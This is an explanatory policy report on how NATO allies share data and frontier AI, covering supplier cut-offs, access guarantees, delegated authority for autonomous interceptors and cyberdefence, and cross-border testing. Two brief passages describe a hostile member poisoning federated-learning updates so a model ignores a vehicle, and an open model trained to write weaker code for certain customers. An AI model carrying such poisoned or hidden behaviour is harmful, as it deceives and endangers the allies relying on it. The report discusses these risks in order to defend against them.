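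These differences limit what a common database can hold. If German law requires officials to delete a phone record after a certain time, they need to know that every ally with a copy has deleted it too, along with any data that software derived from it. A government might also ask an ally for information about its own citizens that it could not lawfully collect itself. A shared system that logs every search makes this easier to detect if someone outside the intelligence services is allowed to read the log.

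### Sharing without moving the raw data

Allies can avoid some of these problems by keeping the raw data at home and sharing something made from it.

| What crosses the border | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | Each ally reports the position, type and time of what it found | Faint traces never get reported |
| Answers to a question | Each ally searches its own data and returns the result | Repeated questions can expose the data |
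| Matches between two lists | Encryption reveals only the entries that both allies hold | A dishonest partner can fill its list with guesses |
| A trained model | Each ally trains on its own data and sends only the changes to the model | Every ally ends up with the same errors |

Detections are the easiest to share, since a short message reveals much less than an image and needs only a weak radio link. But they leave out weak evidence that could be strong when combined. Suppose three sensors each pick up a faint trace that is six times as likely if a tank is present than if not, but each ally reports only traces that are at least ten times as likely, so none is reported. Together, the traces are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as likely if a tank is present, which would raise a 1 per cent chance of a tank to 69 per cent. Allies can recover some of this evidence by lowering the threshold and sending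 a confidence score with each detection.

Allies can use a method called private set intersection to find the names, phone numbers or ships that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Britain and Poland, for example, might each have a list of suspicious phone numbers. Each country scrambles its own list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. With the right kind of encryption, the order of the two keys makes no difference, so a number on both lists comes out the same and every other number stays unreadable. A dishonest partner could enter millions of possible numbers to find out which ones the other country is watching, so both sides need to limit the length of the lists.

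Sharing a model takes the most work and may bring the largest benefit. In federated learning, each ally starts with the same model, trains it on its own images and sends back the changed weights. A central computer averages them, usually giving more influence to allies with more images, and sends out the result for another round. Estonia's model could then recognise vehicles that only Norway has photographed. Ukraine's platform for training on battlefield footage has a similar purpose, but partners bring their models to the data.

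The weights can still leak secrets, as with fine-tuning, and a hacked or hostile member could send changes that teach the model to ignore a particular vehicle. Originator control is also hard to apply, because a country can't withdraw its contribution from a finished model. Before training, allies would have to agree on who may receive the model and what happens if a member leaves. They would also do well to keep some of their national models running as an independent check on the shared one.

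## Who controls access to the shared systems

An ally can hardly take back a model that its partners have already copied. But most allies use the strongest AI as a service, on someone else's machines or under someone else's licence, and the owner can cut off their access. An owner may do this without being hostile, for example because a government wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading or a company thinks a customer has broken its rules.

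### Ways to withhold a shared system

The methods differ mainly in what the ally still has afterwards.

| Method | Who decides | What the ally still has |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The supplier's government | Whatever has already arrived, often with limits on its use |
| Licence or contract terms | The owner of the software or service | A working copy that it may no longer use lawfully |
| Suspending a service | Whoever runs the machines | Nothing, from that moment |
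| Withholding updates | The supplier | A system that slowly goes out of date |
| Withholding source code | The supplier | A system that it can't inspect or adapt |
| Refusing to release data | The country that holds the data | Equipment with less to work on |

Even a small foreign component can give another government a veto. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but the mission-planning software and data fell under ITAR, the American rules on arms exports. Ukraine therefore needed Washington's approval to fire the missiles at targets inside Russia's recognised borders, which it did not get at first, according to *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

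The same commentary describes the Government Reference Architecture, new American software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they can't see substantial parts of the code. Those companies compete with American ones, so they have an interest in complaining. Still, an ally that can't read those parts can't check whether they contain an off switch, or adapt them for a mission that Washington dislikes.

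### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine on 5 March 2025, a few days after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House. It resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. During the pause, the satellite company Maxar also closed Ukraine's access to an American government service that supplied commercial satellite images.

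That month, Russian troops retook most of the ground that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their offensive had begun before the pause, so it is hard to say how much the missing intelligence contributed. The political effect is clearer, since sharing resumed once Ukraine had given Washington something it wanted. That probably made withholding intelligence look like an effective way to apply pressure.

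### Washington's say over the strongest models

Companies vet applicants to Glasswing and Daybreak, the programmes that give selected defenders access to the strongest cyber models, but the US government can overrule the companies. In April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 US federal cyber specialists, then began briefing members of the Five Eyes so they could apply for access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. Long-standing intelligence ties evidently mattered more than NATO membership in deciding which allies OpenAI briefed first.

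*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos at first, and that EU institutions openly demanded access. Washington had some reason for caution, because in a government test Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing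 requirement, but Lawfare considers the result licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A ministry using one of these models to search its software would have kept its record of the flaws already found, but would have had to continue with a weaker model. Nineteen days is a long time in this work, since many attacks begin before a patch comes out. The models came back a week before the Ankara summit, and by then Washington was widening allied access through Glasswing. European officials had good reason to be frustrated, since they could not plan around either decision.

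The European Commission responded on 7 July, the day the summit opened, with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The plan criticises companies and foreign governments for deciding who may use these models without explaining their criteria. It promises a "blueprint for structured access" by the end of 2026. The blueprint will suggest which European organisations should qualify, what security they need and how companies can give them advance notice of new access programmes. It should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly.

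The blueprint will be guidance, however, and will impose no new obligations on AI companies. The plan also includes a shared platform for testing cyber models, but participants will have to bring their own access keys, so it won't help an organisation that has none. A European centre for evaluating models before release, due in 2027, could give the EU earlier warning of what a model can do, but no right to use the model.

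### Who slowed Ukraine's satellite links

Ukraine controls many of its drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and through Starshield, the military version, which uses the same satellites. On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers began reporting that Starshield terminals had stopped working on fast-moving drones. By the next day the terminals worked in motion again, but only at up to 160 kilometres an hour. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour.

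These limits were deliberate. Musk at first wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits on Starshield (Meduza, *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day*, 2026). Ten days later he wrote "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). He now said that SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms. Musk's admission covered Starlink, and he still held the government responsible for Starshield (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026).

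Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Starshield needed to be slowed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) carries their account and a senior US official's denial that the president had made any such request. The White House didn't answer questions about whether anyone else there had. *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance hinted at coordination with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence issued denials.

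Most likely, SpaceX limited Starlink on its own authority and someone in the White House ordered the limit on Starshield. SpaceX's role is fairly certain, because Musk admitted it. The evidence for the White House order comes from anonymous officials, though a senior Ukrainian official also said Kyiv had heard the same from Washington.

The Starlink speed limits may have been a response to Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop the attacks, which he blamed for high energy prices before the American midterm elections. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Zelensky saw the limits as retaliation for refusing. American officials had also threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches, though Trump said on 14 October that the United States was still sharing intelligence.

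The limits disrupted strikes, deliveries to front-line soldiers and the interception of Russian drones, and commanders reported losing drones. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its link above 160 km/h can't catch one from behind. It can still hit a Shahed coming towards it, but the pilot gets only one chance.

Nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out who had authorised the limits. He first referred them to the Pentagon's policy office, which replied that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. He then declined to investigate, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Speed limits were back by 13 November, Bellini (2026) reports in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*. SpaceX said it had changed nothing.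 Two senators gave the company until 30 November to explain who had authorised any restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026).

Ukraine isn't in NATO and has no American promise of defence, so Washington would probably hesitate longer before cutting off Poland's access. But a treaty doesn't change who is able to do it. Musk had already cut off Starlink in parts of Ukraine in 2022 because he feared Russian escalation. An aide told the Associated Press that congressional concern about his control was part of the reason the Pentagon has Starshield. Moving control from the company to the government made Ukraine's access depend on the White House instead of Musk.

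### The Pentagon's contracts and its offer to allies

In 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies for its classified systems. It had already committed about $800 million to contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). No European defence ministry has an AI budget of that size.

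Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in Washington on 9 September that NATO and Five Eyes partners lacked America's resources, experience and scale, and that his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made. This help is useful because it takes a long time to learn by trial and error how to accredit a model or write a contract for one. But as The Next Web points out, allies who learn from the Pentagon will probably end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. It also notes that Ukraine has achieved a great deal with cheap systems that it improves every few weeks, without as much computing power as America has.

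Choosing an American supplier doesn't guarantee smooth access either. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the safeguards on its models, while the National Security Agency kept testing the company's Mythos model, as Axios reported in April. If an ally had built a shared system around Anthropic's models, the United States, its most important partner, could have refused to connect to it because of a dispute the ally had no part in.

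### Four ways to secure access

The quickest arrangement is for allies to keep buying from American companies and ask for guarantees. They would get the best models immediately and pay only for what they use. Their protection against a cut-off would depend entirely on the guarantees, which hardly exist yet.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly build and own the computing clusters for frontier models. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for. Partners in that programme are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and when they get their aircraft. Under the same arrangement, an ally in the lowest tier of an AI programme would have a right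 to the models but might have to wait for them. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate. His argument about sharing costs has probably weakened since 2024. He expected training clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which allies could help to borrow, but American companies were on course to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The US government needs less allied money if investors provide it.

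Belfield's argument about allied resources has held up better. A Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. If the United States shut its allies out, they could in principle withhold these machines and chips and build their own system. Belfield considers this clearly a second-best option, partly because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China and could hardly risk a dispute with the United States.

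In a brief on European NATO and AI, ICDS (2026) wants European allies to be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States, which would mean building a whole European industry for it. ICDS is concerned about losing access, but it also argues that current American policy puts speed above many of the safeguards in NATO's own AI strategy, so European forces could end up with systems that don't follow the principles they agreed to.

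ECFR concentrates on command software rather than frontier models. It proposes that all participating governments be able to read the source code, and that an independent multinational body certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of Linux while many companies adapt it. If the United States refused, the EU, Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine would build their own system. This looks achievable, since Ukraine built its Delta system during a war, but ECFR says only that the cost would be high. Access to the source code also wouldn't help much if the software sent its hardest questions to an American model.

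*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo written mainly by researchers at universities and policy institutes, including Oxford, makes the most ambitious proposal. It proposes that mid-sized states, which it calls "bridge powers", train frontier models together. Training a model costs the same however many countries share it, so it makes sense to split that cost, although the cost of running the model rises with use. The memo cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those 87 presumably have well-paid jobs in America, so the project would have to persuade them to return.

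| Arrangement | Capability | Cost to allies | Speed | Security of the weights | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supply with guarantees | Best available | Low at first, then continuing fees | Immediate | Depends on the companies, and each local copy adds some risk | High now, moderate with strong guarantees |
| American-led partnership (Belfield) | Best available | Very high, but shared with the United States and companies | Years | Better than a company's, worse than a national project's | Moderate, and higher for lower tiers |
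| European AI base (ICDS, ECFR) | Behind the frontier at first | High | Years, sooner for command software | Under European control but unproven | Low for software, high for chips |
| Joint development by mid-sized states (Abecassis and colleagues) | Near the frontier if it succeeds | Tens of billions of dollars | Years | Many members, so many places to steal from | Low for models, high for chips |

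Abecassis and colleagues rate their own proposal best on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, but their projections give reasons to doubt the competitiveness rating. They expect the leading training run to cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster to cost $10.8 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. A group of rich countries could afford this, since the 2028 cluster would cost about half of what NATO members plan to spend on counter-drone defences. But the money would pay for one attempt at a leading model, while several American companies make their own attempts, and the price roughly doubles every year.

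Europe's planned "gigafactories" are each supposed to have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Five of them would hold over half a million chips, but at separate sites, and training a frontier model works best in one place. The builders would also have to buy the chips, largely from American designers, so the United States could block chip sales instead of access to a model. Chips already delivered would keep working.

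### The case for American leadership

In October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 14 times the other six G7 members' combined 79,000, according to Abecassis and colleagues. American companies also already sell the models that a joint project would spend years trying to match.

A simple calculation favours using American models even if the supply is unreliable. Suppose an ally rates the best American model at 100 and the best model it controls itself at 70, and loses access to the American one for 19 days a year. If it uses its own model only on those 19 days, it averages 98.4, compared with 70 if it uses its own all year. But the 19 days won't fall at random. A cut-off caused by a political quarrel is most likely when the ally is doing something dangerous that Washington opposes, which may be when it most needs the system.

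The risk of theft is a more serious argument for keeping the weights in few hands. If an enemy steals them, every ally loses its lead at once and the theft can't be undone, whereas a supplier's cutoff harms only the ally that is cut off. Each new partner in a joint project brings more staff and buildings to protect. Belfield notes that in 2024 none of the companies met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and stopping hostile states requires a higher one. He thinks a single government could guard the weights best.

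Europe also relies on the United States for satellites, aerial surveillance and nuclear deterrence, so independence in AI alone would remove only one of several ways the United States could put pressure on Europe. These arguments are good reasons to use American companies as the main supplier, but weak reasons to have no alternative, because a modest fallback would cost little compared with the harm of losing the service in a war.

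### Whether open-weight models solve the problem

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on an isolated machine, where no supplier can switch it off. Such models are good enough for many defence tasks. CERT-EU's system for finding and repairing flaws uses publicly available models, and the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* predicts that open models will keep narrowing the gap with closed ones.

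The gap still matters. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated it at about three months in some capabilities and more than six months in general. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on its simulated network showed that a lag of that length can make the difference between failure and success. An ally that used only open models might spend most of a war defending itself with tools a generation older than its attacker's. This would matter less if the attacker also had only open models.

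Abecassis and colleagues also note that Meta's Llama licence rules out most military uses. Meta has made exceptions for the United States and a number of allies, but it can drop those exceptions from the licence for its next model. Companies may also stop releasing open models. Once these models are capable enough to worry governments about cyberattacks or weapons, security agencies will press for their withdrawal, and the gap could grow again.

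The best open models in 2026 come from China, which is awkward for an alliance that may have to defend itself against Chinese intelligence. A NATO team can run a Chinese model without sending any data to China, but the developer may have trained the model to behave harmfully, such as by writing weaker code for certain customers. Testing reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

Open models therefore limit how much an ally would lose if it were cut off from American models. If it already had the chips, the staff and an accredited system to run a replacement, it could switch to open models perhaps half a year behind the ones it lost. But open models wouldn't give it the next frontier model, and they can't replace a satellite link or another country's intelligence.

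### What a credible guarantee would contain

The government that can order a cut-off has to sign the guarantee of access. A company can't promise to disobey its own government, so a contract in which OpenAI or Anthropic promised not to suspend a customer would have given little protection against the export controls of June 2026. The United States could approve exports to named allies in advance, for agreed purposes such as defending allied territory and networks. It would still have to say whether the approval covers operations it dislikes. The refinery dispute suggests that this clause would be the hardest to negotiate.

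Allies would also need copies of the weights on machines in their own countries, with the right to keep using them after a dispute. A local copy gives no protection if the weights are encrypted and only the supplier's server in California can issue the keys, so the allies or a neutral party must hold a working set of keys.

Escrow is a compromise for suppliers that won't hand over copies. An independent agent stores the weights, supporting code, keys and instructions, and releases them if the supplier stops the service for a reason the contract doesn't allow. The agent should be outside the supplier's country, where that government can't give it orders. It should also test the stored copy regularly, because otherwise nobody would discover until an emergency that the copy was incomplete and useless.

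A stored copy loses value as newer models appear. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months and both keep improving at the same pace, the copy stays ahead of the open models for about six months. After that, the ally might as well switch to an open model. Local copies are therefore a temporary solution, so the guarantee should also cover new versions and security patches.

The notice period should be at least as long as the switch takes. If an ally needs six months to get a replacement accredited, one month's notice would leave it without a service for five months unless it had a local copy. If a second supplier were already accredited and running, the switch might take only a few days. Having two American suppliers protects against one company's decision to withdraw, but an export control can stop both, so at least one alternative should be a European model or an open one.

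Suppliers would reasonably want an exception for emergencies, such as an intruder taking over an ally's account. The guarantee could let them suspend service for a few days and require the approval of several governments for anything longer. Belfield describes a technical version of this idea for training runs, in which chips start work only after all the parties have signed cryptographically, so each party has a veto. For longer suspensions, requiring approval from five of eight partners would prevent the supplier from acting alone and the targeted ally from blocking a justified decision.

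Every suspension should also carry the name of the official who ordered it, because a promise is hard to enforce when nobody admits to breaking it. After ten days of restrictions on Ukraine's drones, an inspector general, a policy office and nine senators had not publicly established who was responsible.

Allies can test much of this in an exercise. They could disconnect the main supplier for a day, measure how long staff take to switch to the stored copy or the second supplier, and note which tasks stop working.

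## Who may let an allied system act on its own

An ally with guaranteed access to a shared system still needs to know who may let that system act without asking first. A ballistic missile from Iran can reach Turkey in minutes, too quickly for 32 governments to reach a consensus. Yet NATO's air defences intercepted Iranian missiles over Turkey on four days in March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). This was possible because the allies had agreed in advance who may fire and at what.

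### Delegated authority and national caveats

In this arrangement, called delegated authority, governments agree on the rules once and a commander applies them to each case. Rules of engagement set out when military units may use force. For a NATO mission, the North Atlantic Council agrees the rules unanimously and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) carries them out, as Jozwiak explains in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes* (2025). Each mission has its own rules, and NATO keeps them secret so that enemies have to guess.

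Countries that lend their forces to a mission can attach conditions, known as national caveats. If NATO asks Italian jets to shoot down drones over Poland, a military chief, the defence minister or the prime minister in Rome may have to approve, depending on the arrangement. Other countries leave the decision to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). A military official told Defense One (2025) that some of these limits come from national law and others from a requirement for political approval.

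Even one phone call to get permission can take too long. Vilnius is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, and a Shahed drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in ten minutes. If radar operators need two minutes to identify the drone and an interceptor needs four to reach it, only four minutes remain to get permission.

At Ankara, the allies removed much of this delay over the Baltic states. An air defence mission replaced the peacetime patrols that had flown there since 2004 on 1 August 2026, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes how authority to fire now passes from SACEUR through an air operations centre at Uedem, Germany, to the pilot. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said "there are no longer any restrictions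 preventing the pilot from pressing the button", though countries may still limit how their own jets are used.

In mid-September Italian jets shot down a drone, probably Russian, over Lithuania, Daily Baltic reported in *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). But allied jets had already shot down drones over Estonia in May and Latvia in June, under the old air policing rules, so it is hard to say how much time the change to an air defence mission saves.

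A pilot can look at an object and decide not to fire. When software makes that final decision, someone has to write down beforehand everything the pilot would have checked.

### A network intrusion that crosses a border

Suppose monitoring software at NCIA, NATO's technology agency, detects an intruder spreading from a Danish military network. The software could cut the network's link to a Norwegian hospital that treats soldiers or its link to a Norwegian radar station.

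Defenders may have very little time to respond to an attack. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya, which destroyed data on the computers it infected, brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in about 45 seconds. It also spread abroad and disabled systems at a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania. But the AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test typically needed 15 hours or more, which is long enough to wake a duty officer. At the start of an attack, it may be impossible to tell whether it will be fast or slow.

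NCIA can close NATO's side of a link but has no authority over the hospital's machines. Norway and the hospital would have to agree in advance on what the software may do there, such as locking one account, blocking traffic from Denmark or disconnecting the whole building.

Cutting a link is worthwhile if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the intrusion is real and would spread, L is the damage that the cut would prevent, and C is the harm that the cut itself does. If losing the link would cost the hospital $20,000 in delays and an infection would cost $10 million, the software should cut the link whenever p is above 0.2 per cent. Money is a poor measure if the same line carries scans to a surgeon, so the hospital should list the connections that patients depend on.

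For the radar link, C may be small on a quiet day and very large during an air raid. If an outage during a raid would do 80 per cent as much damage as the intrusion, p has to exceed 80 per cent to justify cutting the link. An enemy could also fake an intrusion just before a raid to get the allies to cut off their own radar data. A sensible agreement would let the software cut the hospital's link to Denmark on its own but require an officer's approval to cut the radar link, at least during an alert.

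The allies also need a way to reverse mistakes. For example, an automatic cut could lapse after 30 minutes unless an officer on either side extends it. If a patient died because of a mistaken cut, the family would probably have to sue the hospital or the Norwegian state, because NATO has immunity from its members' courts. The software's maker would owe only what its contract provides.

### Interceptor drones over a third country

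Suppose a Dutch unit in Lithuania operates interceptor drones with German guidance software, and its radar picks up a small object crossing from Belarus. Lithuania has let the unit operate in its airspace, the North Atlantic Council has agreed the rules, and SACEUR's officers direct the defence. The Netherlands may have added caveats limiting what the unit can do. Germany has no formal say in whether the unit fires, although its engineers understand best when the software is likely to fail.

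The object could be a Russian attack drone, or a Ukrainian drone aimed at Russian targets that Russian jamming has pushed off course into Baltic airspace, as Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets over the Baltics get authority to shoot down* describes. Shooting down either would be reasonable, since it may carry explosives. But many light aircraft cruise at about 200 kilometres an hour, close to a Shahed's speed, and shooting down one with people in it would be a disaster. NATO officials told Jozwiak that clearance to shoot is much easier to get for an uncrewed drone than for a jet with a pilot. If software makes the decision, its most important task is therefore to tell crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones.

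A commander could approve a set of limits instead of each attack. The limits might allow attacks only in a 20-kilometre strip along the border, on objects below 1,000 metres, between midnight and 4 a.m., and require human review after ten launches. Lithuania could close the strip to civil flights during those hours, which would probably protect light aircraft better than any recognition software. The Dutch crew, the Uedem centre and Lithuania should each be able to call off the interceptor drones. Jamming may block a radio order, so an interceptor also needs to end its attack automatically after a set time.

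Großwald argues that under the new mandate, NATO's military command is responsible for a misidentification over Vilnius, rather than a national government. This may be true politically, but the legal position has changed less. The allies' 1951 agreement on forces stationed in one another's countries normally requires the country that sent the troops to pay 75 per cent of damages to third parties and the host to pay 25 per cent. If the interceptor falls on a farm and causes €400,000 of damage, the Netherlands pays €300,000, Lithuania €100,000 and Germany nothing. The Dutch could recover money from the German company only if their contract allowed it. The formula doesn't cover war damage, so after a real attack the governments would have to negotiate.

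| | Network intrusion | Interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | NCIA for NATO's side of the link, Norway and the hospital for theirs | The North Atlantic Council, SACEUR and Lithuania, within Dutch caveats |
| Who can stop the system | NCIA's duty officer, and hospital staff on their own machines | The Dutch crew, the Uedem centre and both governments |
| Who answers for an error | The hospital and Norway to patients, NCIA to the allies | The Netherlands and Lithuania for damages, SACEUR to the allies |

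### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

Countries may protect their own networks and airspace without declaring that an armed attack has happened, so neither of these cases requires Article 5. They would invoke it to ask for a collective response to a cyberattack.

NATO has deliberately not said how bad such an attack would have to be. An official told Pearson and Landay (2022) that this was a "political decision" for the allies, and that the response could range from sanctions to conventional forces. The victim would present evidence of the damage and of who caused it, and the Council would have to agree unanimously.

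A cyberattack that blew up a refinery would be a fairly clear case for invoking Article 5. *NATO Self-Defense* (2025) points out that it is much less clear how to treat attacks with no physical effects, such as economic disruption or manipulated data. In 2022 Iranian hackers shut down many of Albania's online government services. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

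If NATO published an exact threshold, an enemy could attack just below it. For the same reason, the allies have said that several smaller attacks may together count as an armed attack. The Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* explores how the Council might add up events. However, it is harder to prove that one state was behind several attacks than behind one. If investigators are 80 per cent sure that a state was behind each of three attacks, and the judgements are independent, the chance that it was behind all three is only 51 per cent. Gathering this evidence can take weeks or months, so there is no need for software to make the decision quickly.

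### Cyber operations that members lend to NATO

NATO relies on its members to volunteer operations against enemy networks, as Breaking Defense's *NATO To ‘Integrate’ Offensive Cyber By Members* (2018) describes. It doesn't break into those networks itself. For example, a NATO commander might ask for an enemy air defence network to stop working for two hours on a particular night. A willing ally then plans and carries out the operation under full national control, according to C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited centre that studies military command. The commander gets the result but has no authority over the people or tools that produce it. The ally may not have to say whether an AI agent chose the steps.

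Countries have a strong reason to keep this control. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* explains that an enemy can copy a cyber weapon and will eventually repair the flaw it uses. A country that told 31 allies how its weapon worked would risk losing it before the first use. But the secrecy makes it hard for the commander to check whether the operation is legal, or whether the weapon could spread to a network that another ally depends on.

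C2COE regards this arrangement as a practical adaptation rather than a flaw. That seems fair for a few carefully planned operations, but the arrangement works badly alongside automated cyberdefence. The lent operation may rely on a software vulnerability that another ally's AI agents find and report the day before it starts, and the lender can't ask that ally to leave the vulnerability alone without revealing it, so commanders should always have another way to do the job.

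### NATO's principles and Washington's change of course

In a 2021 strategy, the allies agreed on six principles for military AI. They committed to using it lawfully, keeping people clearly responsible, making systems understandable enough to review, testing them for defined uses, being able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways, and reducing bias. The principles also apply to autonomous systems, but they require only what NATO calls "appropriate human-machine interaction", so the hospital link and the interceptors could both comply without a person approving each action. A review board helps the allies apply the principles, according to NATO (2022), but the strategy contains no penalty for a member that ignores them.

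The United States had led much of the work on responsible military AI, and ICDS writes that Europeans assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would follow the principles of responsible use. In January 2025, President Trump made American "dominance" in AI official policy. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote, in a memo from the renamed Department of War (2026), that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and ordered the creation of a board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He also wanted the military to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use" so that suppliers can't add restrictions. In June Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies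 to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

European governments, as ICDS describes them, put more weight on safety, transparency and accountability, and don't treat speed as an end in itself. The American and European positions differ, but less than their wording suggests. The law of war still binds American forces, and a Pentagon directive from 2023 still calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. European leaders signed the Ankara commitment to powerful AI models, and the Baltic states pushed for faster decisions to fire. The differences over testing are probably the most serious, because an ally that shares a system with the United States is exposed to any faults that American testers missed.

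### Trusting another country's test

NATO members do not yet have a common way to test AI and recognise each other's results, so Lithuania, for example, would have to judge a Dutch or German certificate for itself. NATO's 2024 AI strategy aims only for "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing system, using a network of test centres. The EU is developing its own testing frameworks, and the GLOBSEC US Foundation warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between these and NATO's.

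Lithuania would need to know which version of the software the testers used, on which drone, with what settings and in what weather. The number of tests is just as important. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because a system with that error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. A system that passes all 300 of its tests could therefore still attack the wrong object once in every 100 decisions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a mistake, which is practical only with recorded or simulated flights. The tests also have to include hard cases such as light aircraft, because testing only on Shaheds would not show how the system responds to them.

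A certificate covers only the version the testers examined. Suppose the old version misclassifies 200 of 10,000 recorded objects and the update misclassifies 100. The old version may have classified 50 of those 100 correctly, and all 50 could be light aircraft. The supplier should run both versions on the same recordings and give every ally the list of objects on which they differ. Allies also need the right to keep the old version until they have checked that list. If the United States updates its models within 30 days and Germany takes six months to retest, the two countries will usually be running different versions.

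One partial solution is to put the limits on area, height and number of launches in a small separate program that contains no AI. Allies could test this program thoroughly and rarely change it, while engineers updated the recognition model every month. A bad update to the model could still make a drone hit the wrong object inside the agreed strip, but it could not send the drone outside the strip.

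### Whether a person's approval is a safeguard

Many governments want a person to approve each use of force, which is known as keeping a human "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when decisions come too fast. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly argues that people in armed forces stop deliberating when they have less time for each decision, even though they formally remain in charge.

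*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on how soldiers treat an AI's advice, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public.

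This is encouraging, but the conditions were much easier than in war. The survey took about 12 minutes, nobody was in danger, and everyone gave an answer before seeing the AI's, a precaution that commanders may skip in a hurry. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but if an ally certifies a system after poor testing, the certificate could also make human checks weaker.

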